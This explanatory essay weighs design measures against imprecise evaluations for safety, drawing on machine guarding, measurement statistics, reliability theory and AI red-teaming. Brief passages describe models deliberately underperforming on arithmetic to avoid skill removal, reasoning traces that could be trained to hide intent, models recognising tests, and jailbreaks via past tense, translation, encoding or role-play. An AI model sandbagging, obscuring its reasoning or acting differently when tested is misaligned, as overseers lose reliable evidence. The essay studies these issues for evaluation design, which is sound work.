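# Whether safety properties should rest on design or on imprecise evaluation readings

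## What it means to rest a safety property on design or on a test

A safety property is a stated condition whose failure could cause harm, such as "this joint holds its load". For a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, a developer might want "this model's written reasoning reveals its intent". People can try to secure such a property through a design measure, which changes the product, or the process that makes it, so that the failure cannot happen or happens less often. They can also rely on an evaluation reading, which is the result of testing the finished product. Most products get some of both. The dispute is over which to rely on more, especially when the test is imprecise.

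Factory machinery offers a comparison. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator, describes an interlocked guard. Opening it cuts the power and stops the moving parts, and the machine cannot start again until somebody puts the guard back. If a machine has no interlock, an inspector might check each morning for open guards instead. Most days he finds them all, but some days he misses one, and a worker stands next to an exposed blade while the inspection sheet shows a pass. A test result like this, which clears a system that lacks the safety property, is called a false pass.

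Inspectors make mistakes. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* puts the error rate for most inspection tasks at 20% to 30%, citing work published in 1975. Very simple accept-or-reject decisions can have an error rate as low as about one in a thousand, and checking for an open guard is probably closer to this kind of task. Finding flaws in machined parts is much harder. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors examined 140 nuclear weapon parts for eight kinds of defect. They passed 15% of the defective parts and rejected 35% of the good ones.

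### Random and systematic error

Measurement error is the gap between a reading and the true value, and it has two components. The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably across repeated tests, and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably.

Suppose a rule allows a gap of at most 6 mm under a guard, and the gap on one machine is really 7 mm, so the machine should fail. The gauge's readings scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 mm, so a single reading is 6 mm or less about 31% of the time. If the tester averages 16 readings, the standard deviation of the average is $2/\sqrt{16} = 0.5$ mm, and the chance of a false pass drops to about 2%.

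If the same gauge has a worn tip that takes 2 mm off every reading, the readings now scatter around 5 mm, and the machine passes on a single reading 69% of the time. Averaging 16 readings raises that to 98%, because it reduces the jitter but not the bias. The tester ends up more confident in the wrong answer than if he had measured once.

Pass-or-fail checks work the same way. An inspector who misses one open guard in five at random will miss the same guard on three independent visits only 0.8% of the time ($0.2^3$). But if the open guard is at the back of the machine and his route never goes there, he will miss it however many times he visits.

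A tester who knows about the worn tip can correct for it by adding 2 mm to each reading. But the causes of systematic error can be unknown, as the JCGM notes, and a tester can correct only for known errors. Even specialists get confused about how much repeated readings help. Eurachem's *Using repeated measurements to improve the standard uncertainty*, a leaflet for analytical laboratories, exists because analysts are often unclear about when to divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of readings and when to leave it unchanged. In the weapons-parts experiment, See tried a phased scheme as well, using inspectors' own confidence ratings to guide further inspections, and found that it did not effectively improve overall accuracy. Blind spots shared by the inspectors could explain that result, but so could confidence ratings that carry little information.

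### A design measure needs evidence too

The interlock also has weaknesses. In principle it makes the failure impossible, but someone on the factory floor can tape down the switch. OSHA lists similar limitations for interlocked guards, which need careful adjustment and maintenance and "may be easy to disengage".

Germany's statutory accident insurers asked 839 people, most of them occupational safety professionals, how often workers defeat machine safeguards. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports their average estimate, which is that workers have defeated the safeguards, temporarily or permanently, on 27.2% of machines. Movable guards, the class that includes interlocked ones, had the highest figure, with 45.4% of respondents saying that people defeat them frequently or permanently, against 32.1% for fixed guards. Workers most often do this when clearing a fault,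 because they need to see the machine move. Several respondents reported that the manufacturer's own fitters had explained how to get round the safeguard, or that the machine had arrived with a substitute actuator, a part that makes the switch register a closed guard when the guard is open. The 27.2% is a rough estimate, because the answers varied widely and came from volunteers whom the insurers recruited at trade fairs and seminars and through journals and social media. Unless the true share is far lower, the fact that a machine has an interlock does not establish that its blade cannot turn while the guard is open.

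To get from one claim to the other, someone has to show that the interlock works when fitted, that this machine has one, and that it is still connected. Showing each of these takes a measurement, with its own random and systematic error. The choice between design and testing is therefore one of degree. Choosing design moves the measurement from the outcome (whether anyone is near a running blade) to the process (whether the switch is wired up and in use).

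Inferring risk from the process is often worthwhile, because facts about a process can be much easier to measure than rare failures. Colin Drury, in his part of the paper by See and colleagues, gives the standard industrial example. When a factory expects one defect in a million parts, human inspectors become ineffective at finding defects, so engineers look for precursors instead. If the average of some process variable has shifted by a known amount, they can deduce that defects have become more common without having found any. Drury adds that manufacturers often misuse the technique.

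The main advantage of a design measure is coverage. An interlock acts every time the guard opens, without anyone having to check. But the designer has to anticipate the failure, and the measure usually has drawbacks in use. Fixed guards, which OSHA usually prefers for their simplicity, can block the operator's view and often have to come off for repairs. A broken design measure can also go unnoticed for a long time because everyone has stopped checking.

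A tester doesn't need a theory of why the product might fail. They examine the actual product and may find a fault that no designer had thought of, which is also how designers learn what to design against. But a tester sees only some units under some conditions, and a missed fault produces the same passing result as no fault. See and colleagues observe that engineers often write inspection procedures assuming that inspectors will be 100% accurate.

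A regulator or company that wants the whole argument in one place can ask for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for the saw would contain the interlock drawings, the maintenance log, the inspection results, and the reasoning that connects them to the claim about the blade.

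### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts those numbers until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In later stages, the model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a coding task, the grader might run the code against tests. If a shortcut earns a high score, training makes it more likely, whether or not the developer meant to reward it.

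Many current models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer or act. Monitorability is how well a person or another program can detect misbehaviour by reading that text. If the grader used in training scores the chain of thought as well as the answer, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well but no longer reveals what drives its actions. Keeping the chain of thought away from the grader is therefore a design measure. Measuring how often a reader catches misbehaviour in the finished model's reasoning is a test of the same property. The design measure also needs evidence that it was followed, since developers have later discovered that their graders had scored chains of thought by accident.

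Developers and outside testers gather other evidence about finished models. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. A behaviour evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives a user to finish a task. In red-teaming, people or other models search for inputs that make the model misbehave.

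AI evaluations are subject to both random and systematic measurement error. CeSIA's *Limitations*, the closing section of a textbook chapter on AI evaluations, collects examples, mostly from models of 2023 and 2024. Small changes in the format of the examples in a prompt have shifted measured performance by up to 76 percent, and relabelling answer options from letters to numbers or adding a space can shift accuracy by around 5 percentage points. A tester can treat much of this variation as random error and average over many formats. Weak elicitation, where the tester doesn't do enough to bring out what a model can do, is harder to deal with because it causes systematic error. GPT-4 at first appeared unable to play Minecraft, until researchers connected it to the game through better software. Repeating the original test would have given the same wrong answer each time.

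Evaluations also have a source of systematic error that gauges do not, because a model can deliberately score low. CeSIA reports an experiment in which several models did this on arithmetic after reading that high scores would lead to the removal of the skill. The experimenters had put that information into the models' context, so the result shows that models can do this but is little evidence of how often they do it unprompted.

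CeSIA concludes that an evaluation can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot conclusively prove that it lacks one. This is true, but a clean result can still be informative. Its weight depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the system is unsafe than if it is safe.

### Whether "safe" means anything without a specification

David Manheim's *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a forum post from May 2023 or earlier, raises a problem that comes before any question of a test's accuracy. Manheim points out that verification means checking that a system meets its requirements, so there must be requirements it could fail to meet. A metal rod, for example, is rated to bear a certain load for a given time within a temperature range, so an engineer can test it and pass it for one application and fail it for another. Manheim argues that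 machine learning models have no such requirements. Red-teamers check many known failure modes, but nobody has written down what the model must not do or where people must not use it. He concludes that checking a model's safety without such a standard is "meaningless", and that a model a company releases without one is unsafe.

Three commenters objected. One argued that the same rod in the same car would be exactly as safe if nobody had written the standard, though using it would be a much less sensible decision. Another argued that people can recognise some kinds of danger without a formal definition. ARC, an outside group, had red-teamed GPT-4 and failed to make it do dangerous things, which the commenter took as evidence that it was hard to make it do them. A third said that engineering organisations with standards still drift into accidents. Manheim replied that this shows standards are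 insufficient, not that they are unnecessary.

The rod objection succeeds against the post as written, since whether something will hurt someone does not depend on its documentation. Manheim largely accepted this and offered a longer title, to the effect that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect unless they can say what unsafe would mean in that respect. He answered the red-teaming objection by saying that anyone who can recognise a dangerous result already has some idea of what unsafe means, and that he was criticising companies that claim safety without any such idea. This narrower thesis is hard to dispute, though "meaningless" was too strong.

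Writing the specification is the difficult part. One commenter suggested that requiring a building not to hurt people amounts to requiring that it "doesn't collapse", which engineers can break into specifics such as beam strength, whereas a system that can discuss anything could do almost any kind of harm. Manheim replied that construction standards cover far more than collapse, including radon and fire exits, and that a harder problem does not excuse having no risk model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly contrasts AI systems with aviation and nuclear power, where safety cases rely on well-specified system boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes. An AI system's behaviour varies with the prompt, and its risks change when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools.

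A clean test result supports a claim only about the failures the testers looked for, in the uses they tried. "The model passed red-teaming" therefore has to become something like "these people, with this much time and access, did not get it to do these things".

Design also has limits, because it protects only against the hazards it addresses. An interlock that reliably keeps a blade from turning while a guard is open does not protect a worker from breathing in dust. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, argues that virtually all software accidents stem from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification, a mathematical proof about a program, can show only that two formal models are consistent. If she is right, a developer can follow a specification exactly and still build software that hurts people.

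Design and testing can both still help when the list of failures is incomplete. Red-teamers sometimes find an unlisted failure, which the developer can then add. Some design measures limit harm whatever its cause. For example, a model cannot attack other computers over the internet if the computer it runs on really has no network connection.

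## Statistical theory: what a clean test result can show

A system that fails occasionally will often get through a limited test without failing, so a clean result doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, even after many trials. How high the rate could still be depends mainly on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the probability that the system fails on any one trial, and suppose the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no effect on the others. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is then $(1-p)^n$. This chance shrinks as $p$ grows, so the tester can find the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have been only 5% likely:

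$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on a failure rate at about 3/n when n trials produce no failures. No failures in 300 trials gives a bound of about 1%, and no failures in 3,000 gives about 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

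*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means a clean result would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were above the bound. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, but that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

The rule gives no lower bound above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a practical limit of the standard exact method, because a lower bound above zero requires an extremely large number of samples when harmful outputs are rare. After 3,000 clean trials, a tester cannot distinguish a model that never produces the harmful output from one that produces it once in 5,000 attempts.

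### A target of one failure in a billion hours

For a machine that runs continuously, hours take the place of trials. The usual target for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut that to 340 years.

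Butler and Finelli reached a similar figure by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center. They calculated that a tester would wait, on average, over a million years to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years. They noted that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

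Butler and Finelli then looked for ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate the curve. They tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one program, 23 bugs had to be fixed before the curve predicted a low enough failure rate, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates also assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

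Another approach is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In the best-known experiment, by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

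Testing also cannot establish that a particular set of versions is independent enough. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. The developers could test for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions are independent. They would then claim a rate of about 3 failures in 10 billion hours, when the true rate is over 300 times higher.

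Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops to about 16 months. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at this rate does not shorten the wait.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Littlewood and Strigini made a related argument using Bayesian statistics, which starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Suppose the tester begins with no preference between failure rates and then observes $t_0$ hours without a failure. The probability that a system with failure rate $\lambda$ survives another $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and averaging this over the updated beliefs gives

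$$\int_0^\infty t_0\,e^{-\lambda t_0}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failure.

A tester who starts with more knowledge can claim more, but most of the claim then comes from the starting belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the tester has seen 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. The tester must already believe before the test that the chance is 45.8%, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

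The strong starting belief could come from a developer's record, but if ten out of ten earlier products met the requirement, and the assessor started with no opinion about the developer, the chance that the next product fails to meet it is still 1 in 12. The belief could also come from a mathematical proof, but Leveson pointed out that such a proof covers only formal models. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining such sources would help somewhat, but not enough to reach the aircraft target.

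Researchers later developed conservative Bayesian inference, a more careful way to use this kind of evidence. Most assessors cannot defend an exact probability for every possible failure rate, but they may be able to defend a partial statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than $10^{-3}$". Of all the sets of starting beliefs consistent with such a statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

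Suppose assessors are 90% confident, before any testing, that a system is at least ten times better than its target failure rate. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that it is exactly ten times better and a 10% chance that it just misses the target. To become 95% confident that it meets the target, they need a clean run about 0.83 times as long as the average time between failures at the target rate. The rule of three requires a run 3 times as long as that average. For a target of one failure in 10,000 uses, the prior confidence reduces the test from 30,000 clean trials to about 8,300. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the test would still take about 95,000 years.

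*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount. This is true, but if the assessors had started with 95% confidence, they would have needed no test at all. The more the method reduces testing, the more the safety claim depends on whatever justified the initial confidence.

One possible justification is that the software contains no faults. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that good development practice is evidence that software is fault-free rather than evidence for any particular failure rate. The argument might work for a small shutdown program in a nuclear plant. It is much less promising for machine learning, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rejects it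 for self-driving cars, whose software nobody can expect to be fault-free.

Developers can also gather evidence during use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with a few vehicles and adds more as safe operation accumulates. The evidence from each stage has to justify only the risk of the next. This limits the harm from a wrong early judgement, but some of the evidence comes from exposing the public to the system.

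Testing can still be useful for less demanding targets. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written for Britain's defence research laboratory, Ashmore (2014) notes that 4.61 million clean tests support a claim of at most one failure in a million uses with 99% confidence, and that running this many tests is easy for many small programs. A few programs have so few possible inputs that a 32-core computer could try all of them within a day. Ashmore accepts that millions of hours of testing, unlike millions of short tests, would be barely plausible.

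Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 2011 that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, and denied having set a fixed numerical limit. But they added that once a test is long enough, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the answers can detect wrong ones.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper bound does not tell a decision maker how much more confident to be after the test than before it. The likelihood ratio does. Suppose an unsafe system fails with probability $p_u$ on each trial and a safe one with the smaller probability $p_s$. The likelihood ratio of a clean result in $n$ trials is

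$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n \approx e^{-n(p_u-p_s)}$$

The new odds that the system is unsafe equal the earlier odds times this ratio. The rule of three corresponds to the case where the safe system never fails. In that case, if $p_u = 3/n$, a clean result has a ratio of 0.05, which divides the odds that the system is unsafe by 20.

Kaur's July 2026 preprint, from the laboratory of the security company APIsec, applies this formula to AI red-teaming. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and claims as new only its implications for the design of evaluations. AdvBench, for example, is a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 and a safe model to 1 in 2,000, a clean result on AdvBench has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. That result would lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 44%.

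The same test is much more informative when failures are common. If the unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.5%, then 458 clean prompts reduce the odds by a factor of ten, and AdvBench has more than enough. (Comparing two models is harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one of them fails half as often as the other, at these rates, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each.)

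The number of prompts required is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so any limit on prompts also limits how rare a failure the test can address. Kaur assumes that nobody will run more than 100,000 independent prompts for one kind of harm. For failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a perfect result on that many prompts won't halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for harms this rare and look for other evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is this rare, because good measurements of these rates don't exist.

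Exactly where the line falls depends on Kaur's choices. Halving the odds is a weak standard, and requiring a tenfold reduction would raise the limit to about 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur's safe model also still fails half as often as the unsafe one. If it never failed, a clean result would distinguish the two more easily and the limits would halve. With either change, we can still learn a lot from a few hundred prompts about harms at 1% and almost nothing about harms at 1 in 100,000.

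### One failure compared with none

When a test of 520 prompts produces exactly one harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is $\frac{p_u}{p_s}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{519}$. The table gives the results of Kaur's formulas when the safe model fails half as often as the unsafe one. Ratios below 1 favour the safe model.

| Unsafe model's failure rate | Failures expected from the unsafe model | Failures expected from the safe model | Ratio after no failures | Ratio after one failure |
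|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 500 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A pass is strong evidence of safety if failures are common, because an unsafe model should produce several. If failures are rare, a safe model and an unsafe one will both probably pass, so a pass does little to distinguish them. A single failure is then more informative than a pass, because it is twice as likely to come from the unsafe model. The two results are equally informative at a failure rate of about 1.3 in 1,000.

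Kaur presents this as a correction to critics who think clean results are nearly worthless, and notes that when the unsafe model fails 1% of the time, a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure. The comparison is a little misleading because, at that rate, one failure in 520 also favours the safe model. It is closer to the 2.6 failures expected from a safe model than to the 5.2 expected from an unsafe one. The two results favour different models, with the clean result as the stronger evidence, only when the unsafe model's failure rate is between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000.

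These ratios are about how often a model fails. A claim that it cannot fail at all still falls to a single reproducible failure.

### Better tests compared with longer ones

In an afternoon, a skilled attacker may find harm that thousands of fixed prompts miss. To account for this, Kaur replaces the model's failure rate with the probability that a testing procedure finds harm. This probability is $q_1$ if the model is unsafe and $q_0$ if it is safe. The likelihood ratio of one clean attempt is $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$.

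Suppose a red-teaming campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A clean result is then $0.1/0.9$, or about 0.11, times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one, so it divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If testers instead used a fixed set of prompts, and unsafe models gave harmful answers 1 time in 1,000 and safe models 1 time in 2,000, they would need about 4,400 clean answers to reduce the odds by the same factor.

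Suppose a more aggressive campaign also finds harm in 90% of unsafe models, but in 85% of safe ones too, perhaps because its scorers count borderline answers as harmful. One clean result from this campaign has a ratio of 0.67, and five together have a ratio of 0.13. Those five are slightly weaker evidence of safety than one clean result from a campaign that separates safe from unsafe models well. Readers couldn't tell the two kinds of campaign apart from a report that the attack works on 90% of unsafe models.

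These percentages are illustrative, and Kaur did not measure them. To estimate $q_1$, testers can run the procedure on a reference model they know is unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures catch them. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because testers need a model they know is acceptable. If the model under test can recognise that it is being tested, a success rate measured on the reference model will be too optimistic.

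Testers can also miscount their trials. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial rather than 100. A second trial requires someone else to start from the beginning.

### When the test differs from use

Kaur argues that an evaluation needs enough trials, test inputs like those the system receives in use, and results that generalise beyond the test items. The calculations so far deal only with the number of trials. If either of the other conditions fails, the test has a systematic error, and the rule of three no longer bounds the failure rate in use.

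Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in 3,000 trials, so that the upper bound is 0.1%. If failures appear in the test only a tenth as often as in use, the bound for use is ten times higher, at 1%. In general, if failures are $k$ times as common in use as in the test, the bound is

$$p_{\text{use}} \lesssim \frac{3k}{n}$$

More trials reduce the bound only if $k$ has a known limit. Without one, there is no bound, however many trials the tester runs. Kaur shows this with an extreme case in which a model is harmful only on one type of input, which hardly ever occurs in the test but makes up almost all of real use. The model passes almost every test of ordinary length and fails almost all the time once deployed.

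Kaur also compared test inputs with real ones, using AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts, and 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and about 0.06 with the users' questions. This is weak evidence of a problem, as Kaur partly concedes. The benchmarks imitate attacks and the questions came from ordinary use, so some difference is to be expected. A comparison with real attacks would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

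The third condition, generalisation, fails when a model has learned to refuse certain wordings rather than to avoid the harm. Researchers have got models to answer requests they normally refuse by putting the requests in the past tense, translating them, encoding them or presenting them as role-play. In that case, a clean result on the original wordings is no evidence about the new ones.

Testers can put an upper limit on $k$ by planting failures and counting how many the procedure catches. If it catches at least one in ten, and real failures are no harder to catch than planted ones, then missed failures account for at most a factor of ten. Testers should also allow for the uncertainty in the estimated catch rate, since combining a 95% limit on $k$ with a 95% bound from the test guarantees only about 90% confidence overall.

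Testers can sometimes make a test harsher than real use, so that the bound on the failure rate is too high rather than too low. An engineer, for example, can load a metal part beyond anything it will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is difficult with software, which usually fails on unexpected combinations of inputs rather than under too much of some identifiable stress. Red-teamers try something similar with hostile prompts, but these are harsher than real use only if they cover the inputs on which the model fails.

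### When trials are not independent

The rule of three also depends on independent trials, and benchmark prompts often aren't independent because many are written from a few templates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing the number of trials by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts in each family and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends modeling the correlation itself for published bounds.

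Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how this affects real results. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that 4 prompts had produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. The 1,640 responses were not independent trials, and the card does not include the number that were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that produce a harmful response at least once in five samples (between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence), but not how often a user would receive one.

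Stronger correlation between tests can weaken their evidence much more. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, considered a safety system that should fail at most once in 10,000 demands. In their model, the outcome of each test can depend on the one before. In the extreme case, every test repeats the first outcome, perhaps because the tests are all easy or because the checking program never detects failures. A system that just misses the target would then pass all the tests with probability 0.9999, no matter how many there were.

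They then asked what a cautious assessor should conclude if they mostly trust independence but give a 5% chance to positive correlation. At first, confidence in the system grows with each clean test, much as it would under independence. Later it levels off, and eventually it falls towards zero. If the tests are independent, most systems that meet the target would have failed at least once during a very long series of tests, so a clean record that long is easier to explain by tests that cannot reveal failures.

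Confidence falls to zero because of a very pessimistic assumption. The method looks for the worst case, so it applies all of the suspected positive correlation between tests to systems that miss the target. If the assessor thought that good systems might also have correlated tests, confidence would level off above zero. Salako and Zhao also mention preliminary results showing that the problem is much smaller if the assessor starts with some belief that the software has no faults, a belief that is hard to justify for machine learning.

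They advise checking the test itself when the record looks unusually good, for instance by confirming that the tests are representative and that the checker recognises failures. Some observed failures can even raise confidence. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, confidence that a self-driving car meets its target can approach certainty when the record includes failures, probably because a few scattered failures make it less likely that the tests all share one outcome.

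## Decision theory: choosing between a design change and an imprecise check

Even when developers know how accurate a test is, they still have to decide what to do with the result. Measurement specialists have rules for the simplest case, in which a product must keep one measurable quantity within a limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a JCGM guide republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), sets out the mathematics.

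### Guard bands

Suppose a product's true value must not exceed 10 and the instrument reads 8. Suppose also that errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, that the tester has corrected every known systematic error, and that nobody knew anything useful about the product beforehand. The chance that the product is over the limit is then

$$P(\text{true value} > 10) = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{10-8}{u}\right)$$

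Here $u$ is the standard uncertainty (the standard deviation of the error), and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. If $u$ is 2, the limit is one standard deviation above the reading and the chance is 16%. If $u$ is 0.5, the limit is four standard deviations above the reading and the chance is about 0.003%.

The simplest rule is to accept any reading within the limit, but a product that reads exactly 10 then has a 50% chance of being over the limit. To reduce this risk, testers can set a stricter limit for readings than for true values. The gap between the two limits is called the guard band. ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, describes it as a safety factor in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). The table applies ILAC's standard widths to the limit of 10.

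| Width of guard band | Highest reading accepted if $u$ = 2 | Highest reading accepted if $u$ = 0.5 | Maximum chance that an accepted product is over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1.66$u$ | 6.7 | 9.2 | 5% |
| 2$u$ | 6 | 9 | 2.5% |
| 3$u$ | 4 | 8.5 | 0.16% |
| 6$u$ | −2 | 7 | 1 in a million |

With the common width of $2u$, a reading of 8 passes on the precise instrument and fails on the imprecise one. The manufacturer loses good products because of the imprecision. A product with a true value of 5 would pass almost every time if $u$ were 0.5, but only 69% of the time if $u$ were 2 and 23% if it were 4. At $u = 5$ the highest acceptable reading is zero, so almost nothing can pass if the quantity, like a concentration, cannot be negative. Products with both an upper and a lower limit have the same problem. OIML calculates that when $u$ is a quarter of the distance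 between the limits, only readings in the middle tenth of the range give 95% confidence that the product conforms, and if $u$ is slightly larger, no reading does.

Guard bands can waste many good products long before that point. In OIML's ball bearing example, 4.2% of the bearings wobble too much. A guard band cuts the faulty bearings that reach customers to 0.1% of output, but the manufacturer also scraps good bearings amounting to 7.5% of output, so almost two in three scrapped bearings are good.

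When a wrongful rejection is the worse mistake, the guard band goes on the other side of the limit. If a police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, officers who want 99.9% confidence that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit need a reading of at least 107 km/h.

ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before any measurement, because the same reading can pass with one guard band and fail with another. A laboratory can also report a "conditional pass" for readings inside the guard band, but somebody still has to decide what to do with the product. The ISO guidelines on conformity testing, *Statistical methods*, give no rule for acting on an inconclusive result.

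A guard band protects only against errors whose size the tester knows. If the precise instrument had an undiscovered bias, like that of the worn gauge tip, that lowered every reading by 3, a product with a true value of 11 would pass the guarded limit of 9 about 98% of the time. OIML's method also requires a single quantity with an essentially unique true value. Some AI developers' safety rules include a similar margin, but it is much harder to assign one number with a known error to how well a model's written reasoning reveals its intent.

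### A worked comparison

Decision makers often have a choice between checking a product and changing how they build it. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of containing a hidden fault, and a check catches 60% of faults but wrongly fails 10% of sound systems. The chance of a fault after a pass is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.4}{0.05\times0.4+0.95\times0.9}\approx 2.3\%$$

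Alternatively, the developer could adopt a design measure that cuts the risk to 0.5% when staff apply it correctly. If they misapply it 8% of the time, and a misapplied measure does nothing, the overall risk is

$$0.92\times0.005+0.08\times0.05\approx 0.9\%$$

An audit that finds and corrects 90% of the misapplications reduces this to about 0.5%. On these numbers, the design measure is therefore better than the check, with or without an audit. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

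| Assumption | Risk after passing the check | Risk with the design measure | Risk with the measure and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2.29% | 0.86% | 0.54% |
| The check catches 90% of faults | 0.58% | 0.86% | 0.54% |
| The check catches 95% of faults | 0.29% | 0.86% | 0.54% |
| The system passes three independent 60% checks | 0.46% | 0.86% | 0.54% |
| Staff misapply the measure half the time | 2.29% | 2.75% | 0.73% |
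| The measure cuts the risk only to 3% | 2.29% | 3.16% | 3.02% |

To match the design measure, the check has to catch about 85% of faults, or 91% if the developer audits the measure. Three imprecise checks combined can also do better, but they wrongly fail 27% of sound systems. If the checks share a blind spot, the second and third do not help catch the faults in it.

If the check stays at 60%, it beats the unaudited design measure only when staff misapply the measure more than about 40% of the time. Safety professionals in Germany estimated that workers had defeated the safeguards on 27% of machines, which is below that threshold. An audit mostly solves misapplication, but it doesn't help when staff apply the measure correctly and it barely works.

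All of these inputs need evidence. Testers can estimate the check's catch rate by planting faults. Showing that the design measure leaves a risk of 0.5% is harder. By the rule of three, testers would have to examine about 600 correctly built systems thoroughly and find all of them sound.

The developer could also use both. If a system built with the unaudited measure then passes the 60% check, the risk falls to about 0.4%. However, about 95% of the systems that fail the check will be sound, because so few faulty ones remain. A developer who sees mostly false alarms may start to ignore them.

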